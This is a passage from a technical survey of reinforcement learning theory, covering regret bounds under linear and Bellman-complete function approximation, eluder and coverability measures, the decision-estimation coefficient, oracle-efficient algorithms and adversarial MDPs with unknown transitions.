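LSVI-UCB adds a bonus at the last step. If the learner has equally much data in both feature directions, this bonus is proportional to the length of the feature vector, which is 1 at x = 0 and about 1.41 at x = 1 or x = −1. The average bonus is therefore about 1.41 times as large after B as after A. A linear function must give A and B the same value because their features are identical, so regression gives both a value in between and underestimates B. Capping the estimates at H breaks linearity in the same way. In a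 linear MDP, the average of any function of the next state is linear in the features, so this can't happen. Without that property, errors can multiply at every step of the backward pass.

ELEANOR chooses the weight vectors for all H steps together, from those consistent with the data, to maximise the estimated value of the starting state. It adds no bonuses, so every value function stays linear. Linear functions are also simpler to cover than functions with an elliptical bonus, which saves a factor of √d in the regret. But choosing the weights jointly is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

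*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) introduces a bonus that preserves linearity. The bonus at state s is the average of max_a w·φ(s,a) over random vectors w drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ⁻¹. For each w, this maximum is the value function of a linear Q-function, so planning turns it into a linear function, and averaging over w keeps the result linear. In the example above, the bonus is zero in every last-step state, because there is only one action and w·φ averages to zero. In general, the bonus is at least about 0.4 times the uncertainty about the difference between any two actions, which is what the learner needs to know to choose between them.

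The remaining difficulty is the cap. Without one, the bonus at each step has to cover errors caused by all later bonuses, so the bonuses grow exponentially in H. Golowich and Moitra construct a truncated bonus that stays linear after planning, but the number of episodes and the running time are both of order HdA/ε raised to a power proportional to A. For d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 1, even if that power were exactly A, the bound would be about 4 × 10¹¹ with 4 actions and 10³³ with 10 actions.

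*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) removes the dependence on A when transitions are deterministic, even if starting states and rewards are random. Its algorithm first explores one step of the episode at a time, without using the real rewards.

1. Keep the set of feature directions that the learner has found at step h, which is empty at first.
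2. Invent a reward that pays for features outside these directions, and plan for it.
3. Run the resulting policy. If it reaches new directions often enough, add one of them to the set and repeat. Otherwise go on to step h+1.

Each step has at most d directions to find. The invented rewards and the transitions contain no noise, so regression gives exact answers on the directions the data cover. Errors therefore do not build up from step to step, whereas they do when a learner covers the directions only approximately. The algorithm then estimates the real reward weights from d exploratory policies per step and plans with the estimates. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this last phase alone takes d⁵H³/ε² episodes, or 3.2 billion with d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 1. If there are too many actions to list, the algorithm also needs a routine that finds the best action for given weights, as do efficient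 algorithms for linear MDPs.

An earlier method for deterministic transitions needed a routine that optimises over the features of all states, which is much harder to provide. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm exists when transitions are random and there are many actions.

Ke and colleagues point out that adding features can destroy completeness, because planning must then keep more functions linear. In the example, adding x² as a feature at the last step breaks completeness, since the average of x² is 0 after A and 1 after B. By contrast, if all policies have linear values, adding features preserves that property.

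### When only the optimal value is linear

The weakest assumption is that only Q^⋆ is linear in the features. Weisz et al. (2020) proved that a learner may then need a number of samples exponential in the dimension d, even with a simulator that can start from any state. Their hard problem has exponentially many actions with exponentially small gaps between them, so the proof did not rule out efficient learning when gaps are large. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, showed that without a simulator, a learner may need exponentially many samples even when gaps are large.

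Their construction again uses nearly perpendicular vectors. There are m states and m actions, and state i and action i share a unit vector vᵢ. The dot product of any two different vectors is at most 1/6 in absolute value. One action, a⋆, is best in every state, and the learner has to find it.

- In state i, an action j other than i and a⋆ leads to state j with probability p = vᵢ·vⱼ + 1/3, which is at most 1/2. Otherwise the episode is in effect over. The reward is −p/3.
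- Action a⋆ ends the episode with a reward of vᵢ·v(a⋆) + 1/3, which is at least 1/6.
- Action i, the state's own action, ends it with a reward of 1/8.

The value of being in state j is vⱼ·v(a⋆) + 1/3, so action j is worth −p/3 + p·(vⱼ·v(a⋆) + 1/3) = p·vⱼ·v(a⋆). The negative reward cancels the constant term, so the action's value is linear in the features p·vⱼ, which do not depend on a⋆, with weight vector v(a⋆). The best action is worth at least 1/24 more than any other.

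A learner can get information about a⋆ only by happening to try it or by surviving to the last step, where rewards equal p·vⱼ·v(a⋆). With d = 5,000 and H = 30, there are about 35 million actions, and the probability of surviving is at most one in 500 million. In general, the number of episodes needed is exponential in the smaller of d and H. The construction is weak at moderate dimensions, since the number of actions, m, reaches a million only at about d = 4,000. Making every state easy to reach would not help, because a⋆ could lead to a special state from which all others are reachable, and the learner would still have to find a⋆ first.

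The same problem is easy with a simulator, because the learner can start directly at the last step, where the rewards are the values of Q^⋆ and about d well-chosen state-action pairs determine the weights. This approach works in general for problems with a gap. Estimates with error below half the gap identify the best action in every last-step state. The learner can then start one step earlier, follow these actions to the end, and get unbiased samples of Q^⋆ at that step too. Repeating this back to the first step takes a number of samples polynomial in d, H and 1/Δmin.

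The gap stops errors from spreading backwards. Without it, slightly wrong estimates can select slightly wrong actions, and the resulting errors enter the targets for the previous step. Even with a gap, an online learner can't start this procedure, because it can reach the last step only by playing through the earlier ones.

Polynomially many samples are enough for online learning if transitions, rewards and starting states are all deterministic. Wang and colleagues also prove polynomial bounds for problems with a gap if, for every policy, the shortfall V^⋆ − V^π is not concentrated in a few of the states the policy visits.

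Sparsity also helps. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) assumes that Q^⋆ depends on only k of the d features, up to an error of ζ. The number of samples then grows like d^k, which is polynomial in d for fixed k. The learner gets to within about 2Hζ of the optimum, with no factor of d in the error. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the error is about 0.2.

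The factor H is necessary here, up to logarithms. Suppose that at each step one of two actions gives reward ζ and the other gives none. The optimal value with n steps left is then nζ in every state, which is within ζ of Q^⋆ for both actions. This approximation doesn't distinguish the two actions, so a learner that relied on it alone would lose about Hζ/2. Exploration helps only a little when each reward is hidden at the end of a block of T steps, as in the construction of Du and colleagues, because finding the reward then takes exponentially many samples in T.

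The table orders the assumptions from strongest to weakest, except that neither linear values for all policies nor Bellman completeness implies the other. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Sample cost | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Regret d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ | Polynomial |
| Linear MDP up to an error ζ | Regret dH²√K + H√d·ζ·K | No efficient algorithm known for this rate; polynomial with LSVI-UCB, at an error term of Hd·ζ·K |
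| Every policy's value is linear | H¹⁰d⁷/ε² episodes; regret dH³√K if transitions are deterministic | Polynomial if transitions are deterministic, otherwise open |
| Linear Bellman completeness | Regret dH²√K | Polynomial for a constant number of actions or deterministic transitions, otherwise open |
| Only the optimal value is linear | Exponential in the smaller of d and H, even with a constant gap; polynomial with a gap and a simulator | No polynomial-time algorithm unless NP = RP |

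## General conditions under which regret can be kept low

Tabular, linear and Bellman-complete problems each have their own regret proof. Supervised learning has a single measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, that determines how many examples are needed to learn any class of prediction rules. Researchers have looked for a similar measure in reinforcement learning, especially since Jiang and others introduced one called Bellman rank in 2017. The measure they want would be small for every problem that learners can already solve and would also apply to non-linear functions such as neural networks.

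The learner starts with a class F of candidate Q-functions. A representation condition specifies which functions F must contain. Realizability requires only that F contain Q^⋆, while Bellman completeness requires that applying an exact Bellman backup to any function in F produce a function in F. An exploration condition limits how much the learner must explore to distinguish the candidates.

Representation alone is not enough to keep regret low. Suppose a one-step problem has 1,000 actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give nothing. F contains 1,000 functions, one for each possible position of the reward, so it satisfies both representation conditions. In supervised learning, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the class size, which is only 6.9 here. A learner that must find the reward by trying actions needs about 500 tries on average.

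### Eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how long a sequence of inputs can keep surprising a function class. An input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions g and g′ that nearly agree on the earlier inputs but differ at x:

√(Σ (g(xᵢ) − g′(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε, but g(x) − g′(x) > ε.

The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

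In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the learner has tried actions 1 to k−1 without success. The function with the reward at action k and the one with the reward at action k+1 both fit these results, but they differ at action k. This continues until only one function is left, so the eluder dimension is 999. For functions linear in two features, the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine every other value. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, compare the definition to linear independence. For d features, the eluder dimension is d up to a logarithmic factor.

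Mild non-linearity can make the eluder dimension much larger. A logistic function passes φ·θ through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at its ends, so an observation there gives little information about θ. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) prove that the dimension of such a class can grow exponentially with the largest allowed length of θ. The proven exponent is that length divided by 4,300, so the lower bound matters only when very long vectors are allowed. However, regret bounds based on the eluder dimension often contain the inverse of the curve's smallest slope, and this inverse is about 22,000 when the largest allowed length is 10.

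Bakhtiari and colleagues avoid this factor in the leading term by counting surprises only among functions close to the true one. Among these functions, the dimension is again about d times a logarithm, and the inverse slope appears only in a term that does not grow like √K. They also extend the method to episodic problems with several steps.

### The Bellman eluder dimension

In a problem with many steps, the learner's mistakes come from planning. The Bellman residual of a function f at step h is

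fₕ(s,a) − rₕ(s,a) − Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁(s′,a′), summing over s′.

This is the surplus from the clipping argument, now defined for any function f, and it is zero everywhere when f = Q^⋆. Its expected values at each step under f's greedy policy again sum to the amount by which f overestimates that policy's value.

The Bellman eluder dimension applies the definition of eluder dimension to Bellman residuals, using as inputs the distributions of state-action pairs that different policies visit. A new policy is ε-independent of earlier ones if some function in F has small average residuals under all of them but an average residual above ε under the new one. Averages are easier to estimate than values at individual states, which matters when the learner never sees the same state twice.

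Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi pair this measure with an algorithm called GOLF, which repeats three operations.

1. For every function f in F and every step, compute how well fₕ predicts the targets rₕ + maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁(s′,a′) in past data. Keep f if, at every step, its squared error is at most β above that of the best-fitting function.
2. Among the functions kept, choose the one that gives the starting state the highest value.
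3. Play greedily according to this function for one episode and add the data.

Completeness matters in the first operation because squared error includes noise. If the next value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, even the perfect prediction of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25. GOLF cancels this noise by subtracting the error of the best-fitting function in F, but the difference measures the Bellman residual properly only if F contains the perfect prediction.

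With high probability GOLF never discards Q^⋆, so it is optimistic, and its regret is at most the sum of the average residuals. It kept the function it plays because that function's squared residuals under past policies add up to at most order β. An average residual above ε under the new policy is therefore a surprise, and if the Bellman eluder dimension is d, this can happen in only about dβ/ε² episodes. The n-th largest residual is then at most about √(dβ/n), and summing over n gives 2√(dβK) at each step. Since β is of order ln|F|, the regret is of order

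H²√(d · K · ln|F|).

For infinite classes, a covering number replaces |F|. For linear functions, its logarithm is also about d, which gives the same dH²√K bound as ELEANOR, with no dependence on the number of states. Every class with a low eluder dimension and completeness has a low Bellman eluder dimension, and so does every problem with a low Bellman rank, including tabular and linear MDPs. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi also construct problems where the Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5 but the eluder dimension and Bellman rank are both arbitrarily large.

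### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) take a different condition from offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot act. Such a learner can succeed if the data cover every state-action pair that any policy might visit. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, they define the coverability coefficient as

C = min over μ of max over π, h, s, a of dₕ^π(s,a)/μₕ(s,a).

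Here dₕ^π is the occupancy measure of policy π, the probability that it visits each state-action pair at step h, and μₕ is a single distribution chosen to cover all policies. The best μₕ gives every pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it, so a small C means that one distribution can cover all policies well.

At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. C also equals the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where the sum is largest. Suppose the machine from the earlier example starts out good. At step 2, it is good with probability at most 0.9 (if it was serviced) and worn with probability at most 0.5 (if it was run). With two actions in each state, the sum at step 2 is 2·0.9 + 2·0.5 = 2.8, whereas there are four state-action pairs.

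The coefficient C is never larger than SA and can be much smaller. If a camera shows one of 10³⁰ possible images, but each image reveals which of 20 underlying states a robot is in, C is at most 20 times the number of actions. Adding background traffic that the robot cannot influence does not raise C, whereas the Bellman eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large in such problems.

Under Bellman completeness, GOLF has regret of order

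H²√(C · K · ln|F|),

and it does not need to know μ. With C = 100, H = 10 and a million candidate functions, the bound falls below the trivial limit HK after about 138,000 episodes.

The proof splits the visits to each state-action pair at the point where the pair's visit probabilities under past policies add up to C·μₕ(s,a). Summed over all pairs, the earlier visits add at most 2C to the regret bound, because μₕ sums to 1. After that point, past data cover the pair well enough to bound its residual, and the remaining sum grows logarithmically, as the sum of 1/N does in tabular proofs.

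Weaker kinds of coverage are not enough for online learning. Some offline methods only need data that cover the optimal policy, but every MDP has a distribution that does this, namely the distribution of states and actions the optimal policy visits. The existence of such a distribution cannot guarantee low regret, because some MDPs are hard to learn.

Xie and colleagues left open whether realizability can replace completeness. He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, assume only realizability when transitions are deterministic and the reward arrives as an outcome for the whole episode. For general MDPs they still assume completeness, but they show that a learner can update its policy in fixed batches and keep a coverability bound. When the algorithm must also protect the privacy of each episode's user, their regret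 grows like K^(3/5). After a million episodes that is about 4,000, ignoring other factors, compared with 1,000 for √K.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Coverability and the Bellman eluder dimension are sufficient for low regret, but a problem may be learnable without them. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, introduced a measure that also gives lower bounds. The learner has a class ℳ of possible models, one of which is true, and a current estimate M̂. If V_M(π) is the value of policy π in model M and V_M^⋆ is the best value, the decision-estimation coefficient is

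dec_γ(M̂) = min over p of max over M in ℳ of E[V_M^⋆ − V_M(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̂(π))],

where the average is over policies π drawn from p. M(π) is the distribution of everything the learner observes when it plays π in model M. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))², which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. For a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time, it is about 0.01.

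The decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game in which the learner picks a distribution over policies and an adversary then picks the true model. The learner's loss is its regret minus γ times the information it gains that distinguishes the true model from its estimate. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always find a distribution that either has low regret or reveals that its estimate is wrong.

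An A-armed bandit shows how such a mixture works. If f̂(a) is the estimated mean reward of action a and g(a) is the amount by which it falls short of the best estimate, the learner plays a with probability

p(a) = 1/(λ + 2γ·g(a)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With estimates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and γ = 10, the probabilities are 79%, 14% and 8%. With γ = 100 they are 98%, 2% and 1%.

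This rule gives a coefficient of at most A/γ. By the learner's own estimates, playing actions that look worse adds at most (A−1)/(2γ) to the regret, since each has a probability of at most 1/(2γ·g(a)). If one of these actions is in fact the best, the learner still plays it often enough for the information credit to offset all but at most A/(2γ) of the underestimate of its value. Errors in the estimates of the actions it plays add at most 1/(2γ).

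No mixture of actions does much better. Suppose the estimate gives every action a mean of 1/2, while in the true model one unknown action has a mean of 1/2 + Δ. Averaged over which action is the better one, the learner plays it with probability 1/A, so its expected regret is about Δ and its information gain, weighted by γ, is only about γΔ²/A. With Δ = A/(2γ), the difference is about A/(4γ).

### From the coefficient to regret

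The algorithm E2D (estimation to decisions) estimates the model from past data in each episode, computes the mixture p that attains the minimum for this estimate, and plays a policy drawn from it. With a total reward of at most 1 per episode, its regret is at most

K · dec_γ + γ · Est,

where dec_γ is now the largest coefficient for any estimate and Est is the total squared Hellinger error of the estimates over the run. This follows almost directly from the definition, by adding and subtracting γ times the error in each episode. For a finite class, a standard estimation method keeps Est at about ln|ℳ|.

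Conversely, for any γ above about √K, every algorithm has regret of at least about min{K·dec_γ, γ} on some model. This bound omits logarithms and uses a version of the coefficient restricted to models close to the reference model. In the bandit with A actions, K·A/γ equals γ at γ = √(AK), so the lower bound is √(AK). A variant of the upper-bound argument replaces ln|ℳ| with ln A and gives √(AK·ln A).

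The information term must include everything the learner observes. If the last digits of the best action's reward encoded its index, a learner would need to try each action only once. With 100 actions and a million rounds, its regret would be about 100 instead of 10,000. The Hellinger distance accounts for the information in those digits, but the difference in mean rewards does not.

The table compares the lower bounds that Foster, Kakade and colleagues derive with the optimal rates, leaving out logarithms and factors of H.

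| Problem | Lower bound from the coefficient | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A-armed bandit | √(AK) | √(AK) |
| Linear bandit with d features | √(dK) | d√K |
| Tabular MDP | √(SAK) | √(SAK) |
| Linear MDP | √(dK) | d√K |
| Only the optimal value is linear | exponential in d | exponential in d |

The model estimation error, Est, appears in the upper bound but not in the lower bound. The lower bound is tight for the A-armed bandit, where the upper bound is too large by a factor of √(ln A). For the linear bandit, the upper bound is tight and the lower bound is too small by a factor of √d. A complete theory would therefore need another measure besides the coefficient.

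*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) closed the other gaps by replacing the information credit with a hard limit on how far a model can be from the estimate. The new coefficient is the smallest regret the learner can guarantee against all models whose expected squared distance from the estimate is at most ε². Up to logarithmic factors, K times this coefficient is a lower bound on regret when ε = 1/√K and an upper bound when ε = √(Est/K).

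In the bandit this coefficient is at most 2ε√A, so the two values of ε give bounds that differ by a factor of √Est. That factor is about 3.7 for a million candidate models. For models with a million continuous parameters, Est is of order a million, so the factor is about 1,000. The coefficient shows whether regret can grow more slowly than K, but for large models it leaves the size of the regret very uncertain.

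### Learning from few episodes and computing quickly

These theorems limit the number of episodes a learner needs, but not the time it takes to choose a policy. GOLF has to find the function with the highest starting value among all those that pass its tests at every step, and Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi say that no efficient method for this exists in general. A related algorithm, OLIVE, needs realizability but not completeness. It has no sublinear regret bound, and its planning step is NP-hard in the worst case. E2D has to choose among all mixtures of policies, and even a small tabular problem has far too many policies to list. The bandit rule above is an exception because it needs only one pass over the actions.

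One approach is to assume that the learner has an oracle, a routine that solves a standard task, and to count how often the learner calls it. E2D uses an online estimation oracle, which must predict well on data that arrive one at a time and depend on its own earlier predictions. Such oracles exist only for limited classes of functions. An offline oracle fits a model to a fixed set of independent examples, as in ordinary supervised training.

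*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) gives an algorithm for contextual bandits with general function classes that needs about log K calls to an offline regression oracle over K rounds, whereas an earlier offline version of E2D needs K. For a million rounds, that is around 14 calls instead of a million, ignoring constants.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends this to episodic problems. Its algorithm keeps the same random mixture of policies for long stretches, so the data within each stretch are independent and an offline oracle can be used. To choose the next mixture, it calls a planning oracle that maximises the estimated value plus a logarithmic term that rewards exploration. If K is known, it makes about H·log log K calls to each oracle, which is about 26 for ten steps and a million episodes,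 ignoring constants. An earlier method needs about HS²A·log log K planning calls, which is about 52,000 for the same H and K with 20 states and 5 actions.

Hu and colleagues keep the √K regret rate in the tabular case, but for linear MDPs with infinitely many states, regret grows like K^(3/4). Ignoring other factors, average regret then falls to 0.01 after 100 million episodes, compared with 10,000 at the √K rate. According to Hu and colleagues' comparison, a 2024 algorithm by Deng and others achieves √K for linear MDPs but calls its oracles about K times. The number of calls also doesn't include the time each one takes, so the method's running time depends on the speed of the two routines it uses.

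### Do practical problems meet the conditions?

Deep reinforcement learning often works with random exploration, which can need exponentially many episodes in the worst case. The general conditions do not obviously explain this success. In a deterministic game, some policy reaches each reachable state-action pair with certainty, so the coverability C over all policies is the largest number of pairs reachable at any one step. A game with 10 million states, 10 actions and 100 steps has at least 100,000 states at some step, so C is at least a million. GOLF's regret bound is then vacuous until after 10 billion episodes. Coverability can be lower if F allows only a limited set of policies. Checking completeness for a neural network would require computing the exact Bellman backup of every function the network can represent.

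Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested several earlier bounds on 155 deterministic problems with 10 to 200 steps per episode. Of these, 67 came from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen benchmark and 33 from the MiniGrid gridworlds. They listed every state and transition of each problem, then ran PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on each for up to 5 million steps. The earlier bounds did not correlate well with PPO's success. One of them, for an optimistic algorithm, is SAH steps, which is 10 billion for the game above.

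A simpler property predicted success better, namely whether it is optimal to always choose the action with the highest Q-value under a policy that acts completely at random. This is true in about two thirds of the problems.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the problems with this property and 29% of those without it. Predicting that PPO will succeed when a problem has the property and fail when it doesn't is right in 116 of 155 cases (75%), compared with 61% for always predicting success.

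The property does not guarantee fast learning. The combination lock has it, because the right first action leads to the reward slightly more often than the wrong one even when all later actions are random. But with 50 steps, random play almost never opens the lock, so the learner would need far too many random episodes to notice the difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues defined the effective horizon, which combines how many steps ahead a planner must try every action sequence with how many random playouts it needs to evaluate each one. If one step of lookahead and 100 playouts per sequence suffice, a problem with 5 actions and 100 steps per episode needs about 5 million steps of experience, whereas the worst-case bound is about 4 × 10⁷¹.

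On four different measures, bounds based on the effective horizon predicted the results of PPO and Deep Q-Networks better than earlier bounds did. They also predicted when extra rewards for partial progress or a pre-trained starting policy would help.

The study covers only deterministic problems, where a learner can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions, although Laidlaw and colleagues reported promising early results for random ones. It measures how many steps an algorithm needs to find an exactly optimal policy, not regret. The effective horizon is specific to one environment and one exploration policy, so a low value can explain why random exploration succeeded on a benchmark, but it gives no guarantee for a new problem unless someone can estimate it in advance.

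## Rewards that change, arrive in aggregate or are given as preferences

Nearly all the bounds so far need rewards that follow a fixed rule and reach the learner at every step. In practice, prices and demand change, a doctor may learn only at the end whether a course of treatment worked, and a judge may be able to say which of two attempts was better without being able to score either. The transitions stay fixed in everything that follows. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that if an adversary could choose the transitions as well as the rewards, no algorithm could guarantee sublinear regret in general.

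### Losses chosen by an adversary

In an adversarial MDP, an adversary fixes a separate loss function ℓₖ for every episode k before learning begins. The losses lie in [0,1] and need not follow any pattern. No single policy is best in every episode, so the benchmark becomes the best fixed policy in hindsight:

Reg(K) = Σ Vₖ^πₖ(s₁) − min over π of Σ Vₖ^π(s₁), summing over k = 1, …, K,

where Vₖ^π(s₁) is now the expected total loss of policy π in episode k. If the losses never change, this is the earlier definition of regret. If they do change, the benchmark can be weak. When two actions take turns at having a loss of 1 and a loss of 0, a policy that switches every episode loses nothing, but the best fixed action loses in half the episodes.

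Optimism is not enough when losses are adversarial, because a bonus covers the distance between the average of past observations and a true mean, and adversarial losses have no true mean. UCBVI also plays deterministic policies, which an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict. In a one-step problem with two actions, the adversary can put a loss of 1 on the action the learner is about to take and 0 on the other. Over K episodes the learner then loses K, while the better fixed action loses at most K/2, so regret is at least K/2. The learner must randomise to avoid this.

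The learner can also do better than the benchmark in some episodes and worse in others, so only the totals are comparable. This rules out a step that the sharp proofs for fixed rewards rely on. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026) point out in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* that those proofs first show that the learner's policy is close to optimal in each episode, then use the optimal value function to control errors in the transition estimates.

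### Optimising over occupancy measures

The expected loss of a policy is the sum of qₕ(s,a)·ℓₖ(s,a) over all steps, states and actions, where q is the policy's occupancy measure. This sum is linear in q, and the constraints on q are linear too, because the probability of being in state s′ at step h+1 must equal the sum of qₕ(s,a)Pₕ(s′|s,a) over all state-action pairs at step h. The valid occupancy measures therefore form a convex polytope, and each one yields a policy that takes action a in state s at step h with probability proportional to qₕ(s,a). The learner's task is now online linear optimisation, in which it picks a point in the polytope in each episode and then incurs a linear loss.

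Zimin and Neu used this idea in 2013 for known transitions. After each episode their algorithm moves to the point that minimises

⟨q, ℓₖ⟩ + D(q, qₖ)/η,

where ⟨q, ℓₖ⟩ is the expected loss, D is the relative entropy between the new point and the current one, and η is the learning rate. The second term stops the learner from reacting too strongly to a single episode. In a problem with one state and one step, the rule multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−η·loss) and rescales.

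If the learner sees the whole loss function after each episode, its regret is of order H/η + ηHK, up to logarithms. With η = 1/√K this is H√K. Under bandit feedback it sees the losses only of the pairs it visited, and it replaces each loss by an estimate:

ℓ̂ₖ(s,a) = ℓₖ(s,a)/qₖ(s,a) if the learner visited the pair, and 0 otherwise.

If the learner visits a state-action pair in 1% of episodes and its loss is 0.5, the estimate is 50 in those episodes and 0 in the rest. It averages 0.5, but its variance is larger than under full information. The second part of the regret bound depends on the squared estimates weighted by q, which add up to at most HSA per episode in expectation, compared with H under full information. The bound becomes H/η + ηHSAK, and the best η gives H√(SAK), which is the optimal rate when the transitions are known.

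### What unknown transitions cost

A learner that does not know the transitions knows neither the set of valid occupancy measures nor the probability qₖ(s,a) by which it should divide each observed loss. UOB-REPS (Chi Jin and others, 2020) solves both problems with a confidence set of transition models. It optimises over the occupancy measures of every model in the set and divides each observed loss by u(s,a), the highest probability of visiting (s,a) that any of these models gives the current policy. Since u is at least as large as the true probability, the estimated losses are too low on average, which encourages exploration.

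UOB-REPS has regret of order H²S√(AK), while the lower bound is √(H³SAK). Papers on adversarial losses count the states of all steps together, so they describe this gap as a factor of √S, which is √(HS) in the notation used here. *B²OMD* (Zhang, 2026) traces the gap to the learner planning with a wrong model and underestimating losses by a fraction (u − q)/u. The proof bounds both errors by the error of the whole transition vector, as the short proof for UCBVI does, and gives the same rate.

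Policy optimisation, another family of algorithms, avoids the large optimisation problem over occupancy measures. It runs a separate online learner in each state, which adjusts the action probabilities there using estimated Q-values. Luo and others obtained a regret bound of H³S√(AK) this way in 2021. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (Li and Tsuchiya, October 2026) removed the extra factor of H.

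A month later, *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) achieved the optimal dependence on S. Its algorithm estimates visit probabilities without a transition model. If a policy visits a state-action pair with probability q, the next visit takes 1/q episodes on average, so the algorithm uses the waiting time to estimate the weight 1/q that the loss needs. Keeping the policy fixed while waiting would make learning too slow, so the algorithm keeps updating it and uses rejection sampling, which accepts later trajectories at random so that the accepted ones look as if the old policy had produced them. The acceptance probability depends only on the action probabilities of the two policies, because the transition probabilities are the same under both and cancel. The optimiser now receives losses late, but the proof shows that this delay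 adds no more regret than the estimation errors do. For pairs that would take too long to revisit, the algorithm skips the estimate and adds an exploration bonus.

Their regret is of order H³√(SAK), which is lower than H²S√(AK) only if S is greater than H².

### Matching the lower bound

Also in November 2026, Li and Tsuchiya proved a high-probability regret bound with a leading term of √(H³SAK) in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*. Zhang obtained the same rate for expected regret. For large K, minimax regret with adversarial losses is therefore no larger than with fixed rewards, up to logarithmic factors. Seeing the whole loss function would not improve the rate, because the hard problems used to prove the lower bound share one fixed loss function and differ only in their transitions.

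The table compares the leading terms for 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants, logarithms and burn-in.

| Result | Leading term | Episodes until it falls below HK |
|---|---|---|
| UOB-REPS (2020) | H²S√(AK) | 200,000 |
| Luo and others (2021) | H³S√(AK) | 20 million |
| Li and Tsuchiya, October 2026 | H²S√(AK) | 200,000 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, November 2026 | H³√(SAK) | 1 million |
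| Li and Tsuchiya, November 2026 | √(H³SAK) | 1,000 |

The November algorithm of Li and Tsuchiya optimises over occupancy measures, with two changes. First, it adds temporal-difference errors to the losses. Each error is the value of the state the learner reached minus the average next-state value under its model. The expected sum of these errors over an episode equals the policy's true loss minus its loss under the model. The optimiser therefore accounts for the model's errors, and the model does not have to keep improving. Second, the algorithm estimates each transition probability only once, after observing that transition a set number of times.

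The other change concerns the division by an unknown probability. When the learner observes a loss ℓ, it gives the loss a weight w = 1. In every later episode it passes w·ℓ/c to the optimiser, where c is a constant times a logarithm, and then multiplies w by 1 − q̃/c. Here q̃ is an estimate, taken from that episode's trajectory, of the probability that the old policy visits the pair. As with rejection sampling, the transition probabilities cancel in this estimate. If q̃ equals q on average, the total that the optimiser receives is

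(ℓ/c)·[1 + (1 − q/c) + (1 − q/c)² + …] = ℓ/q,

which is the reweighted loss from before. The learner never has to divide by q or by an upper bound on it.

Zhang keeps the upper bound u but corrects for it. The learner holds its policy fixed for blocks of about 2S episodes and shifts the losses by an estimate of the policy's value function. The transition errors then appear only in products of two small quantities, and the sum of these products grows logarithmically in K instead of as √K.

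The full bound of Li and Tsuchiya still has a large burn-in, which comes from the extra term H⁶S³A²·max(SA, H). With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this term is 2 × 10¹³, and the leading term exceeds it only after 4 × 10²¹ episodes. The burn-in is this long because the frozen estimates must be extremely accurate. With the constants in the proof, each transition has to occur more than 2.5 trillion times before the algorithm uses it, and until then the algorithm ignores whatever follows that transition in an episode. With fixed rewards, the modified MVP needs no burn-in.

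### Linear MDPs and feedback on totals

In a linear MDP with adversarial losses, a policy's expected loss is the dot product of its average features at each step and the episode's unknown loss weights, both written as vectors with dH entries. Each policy is therefore an action in a linear bandit, except that its feature vector depends on the unknown transitions.

For adversarial linear MDPs with bandit feedback and fixed d and H, the best proven regret bound for polynomial-time algorithms fell from K^(14/15) in 2021 to K^(8/9), K^(6/7) and then K^(3/4). After a million episodes, these rates are about 400,000, 215,000, 139,000 and 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √K. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (*Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, 2023) proved the K^(3/4) rate and also showed that √K is possible. Their √K method is not practical because it runs a bandit algorithm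 over an exponentially long list of policies.

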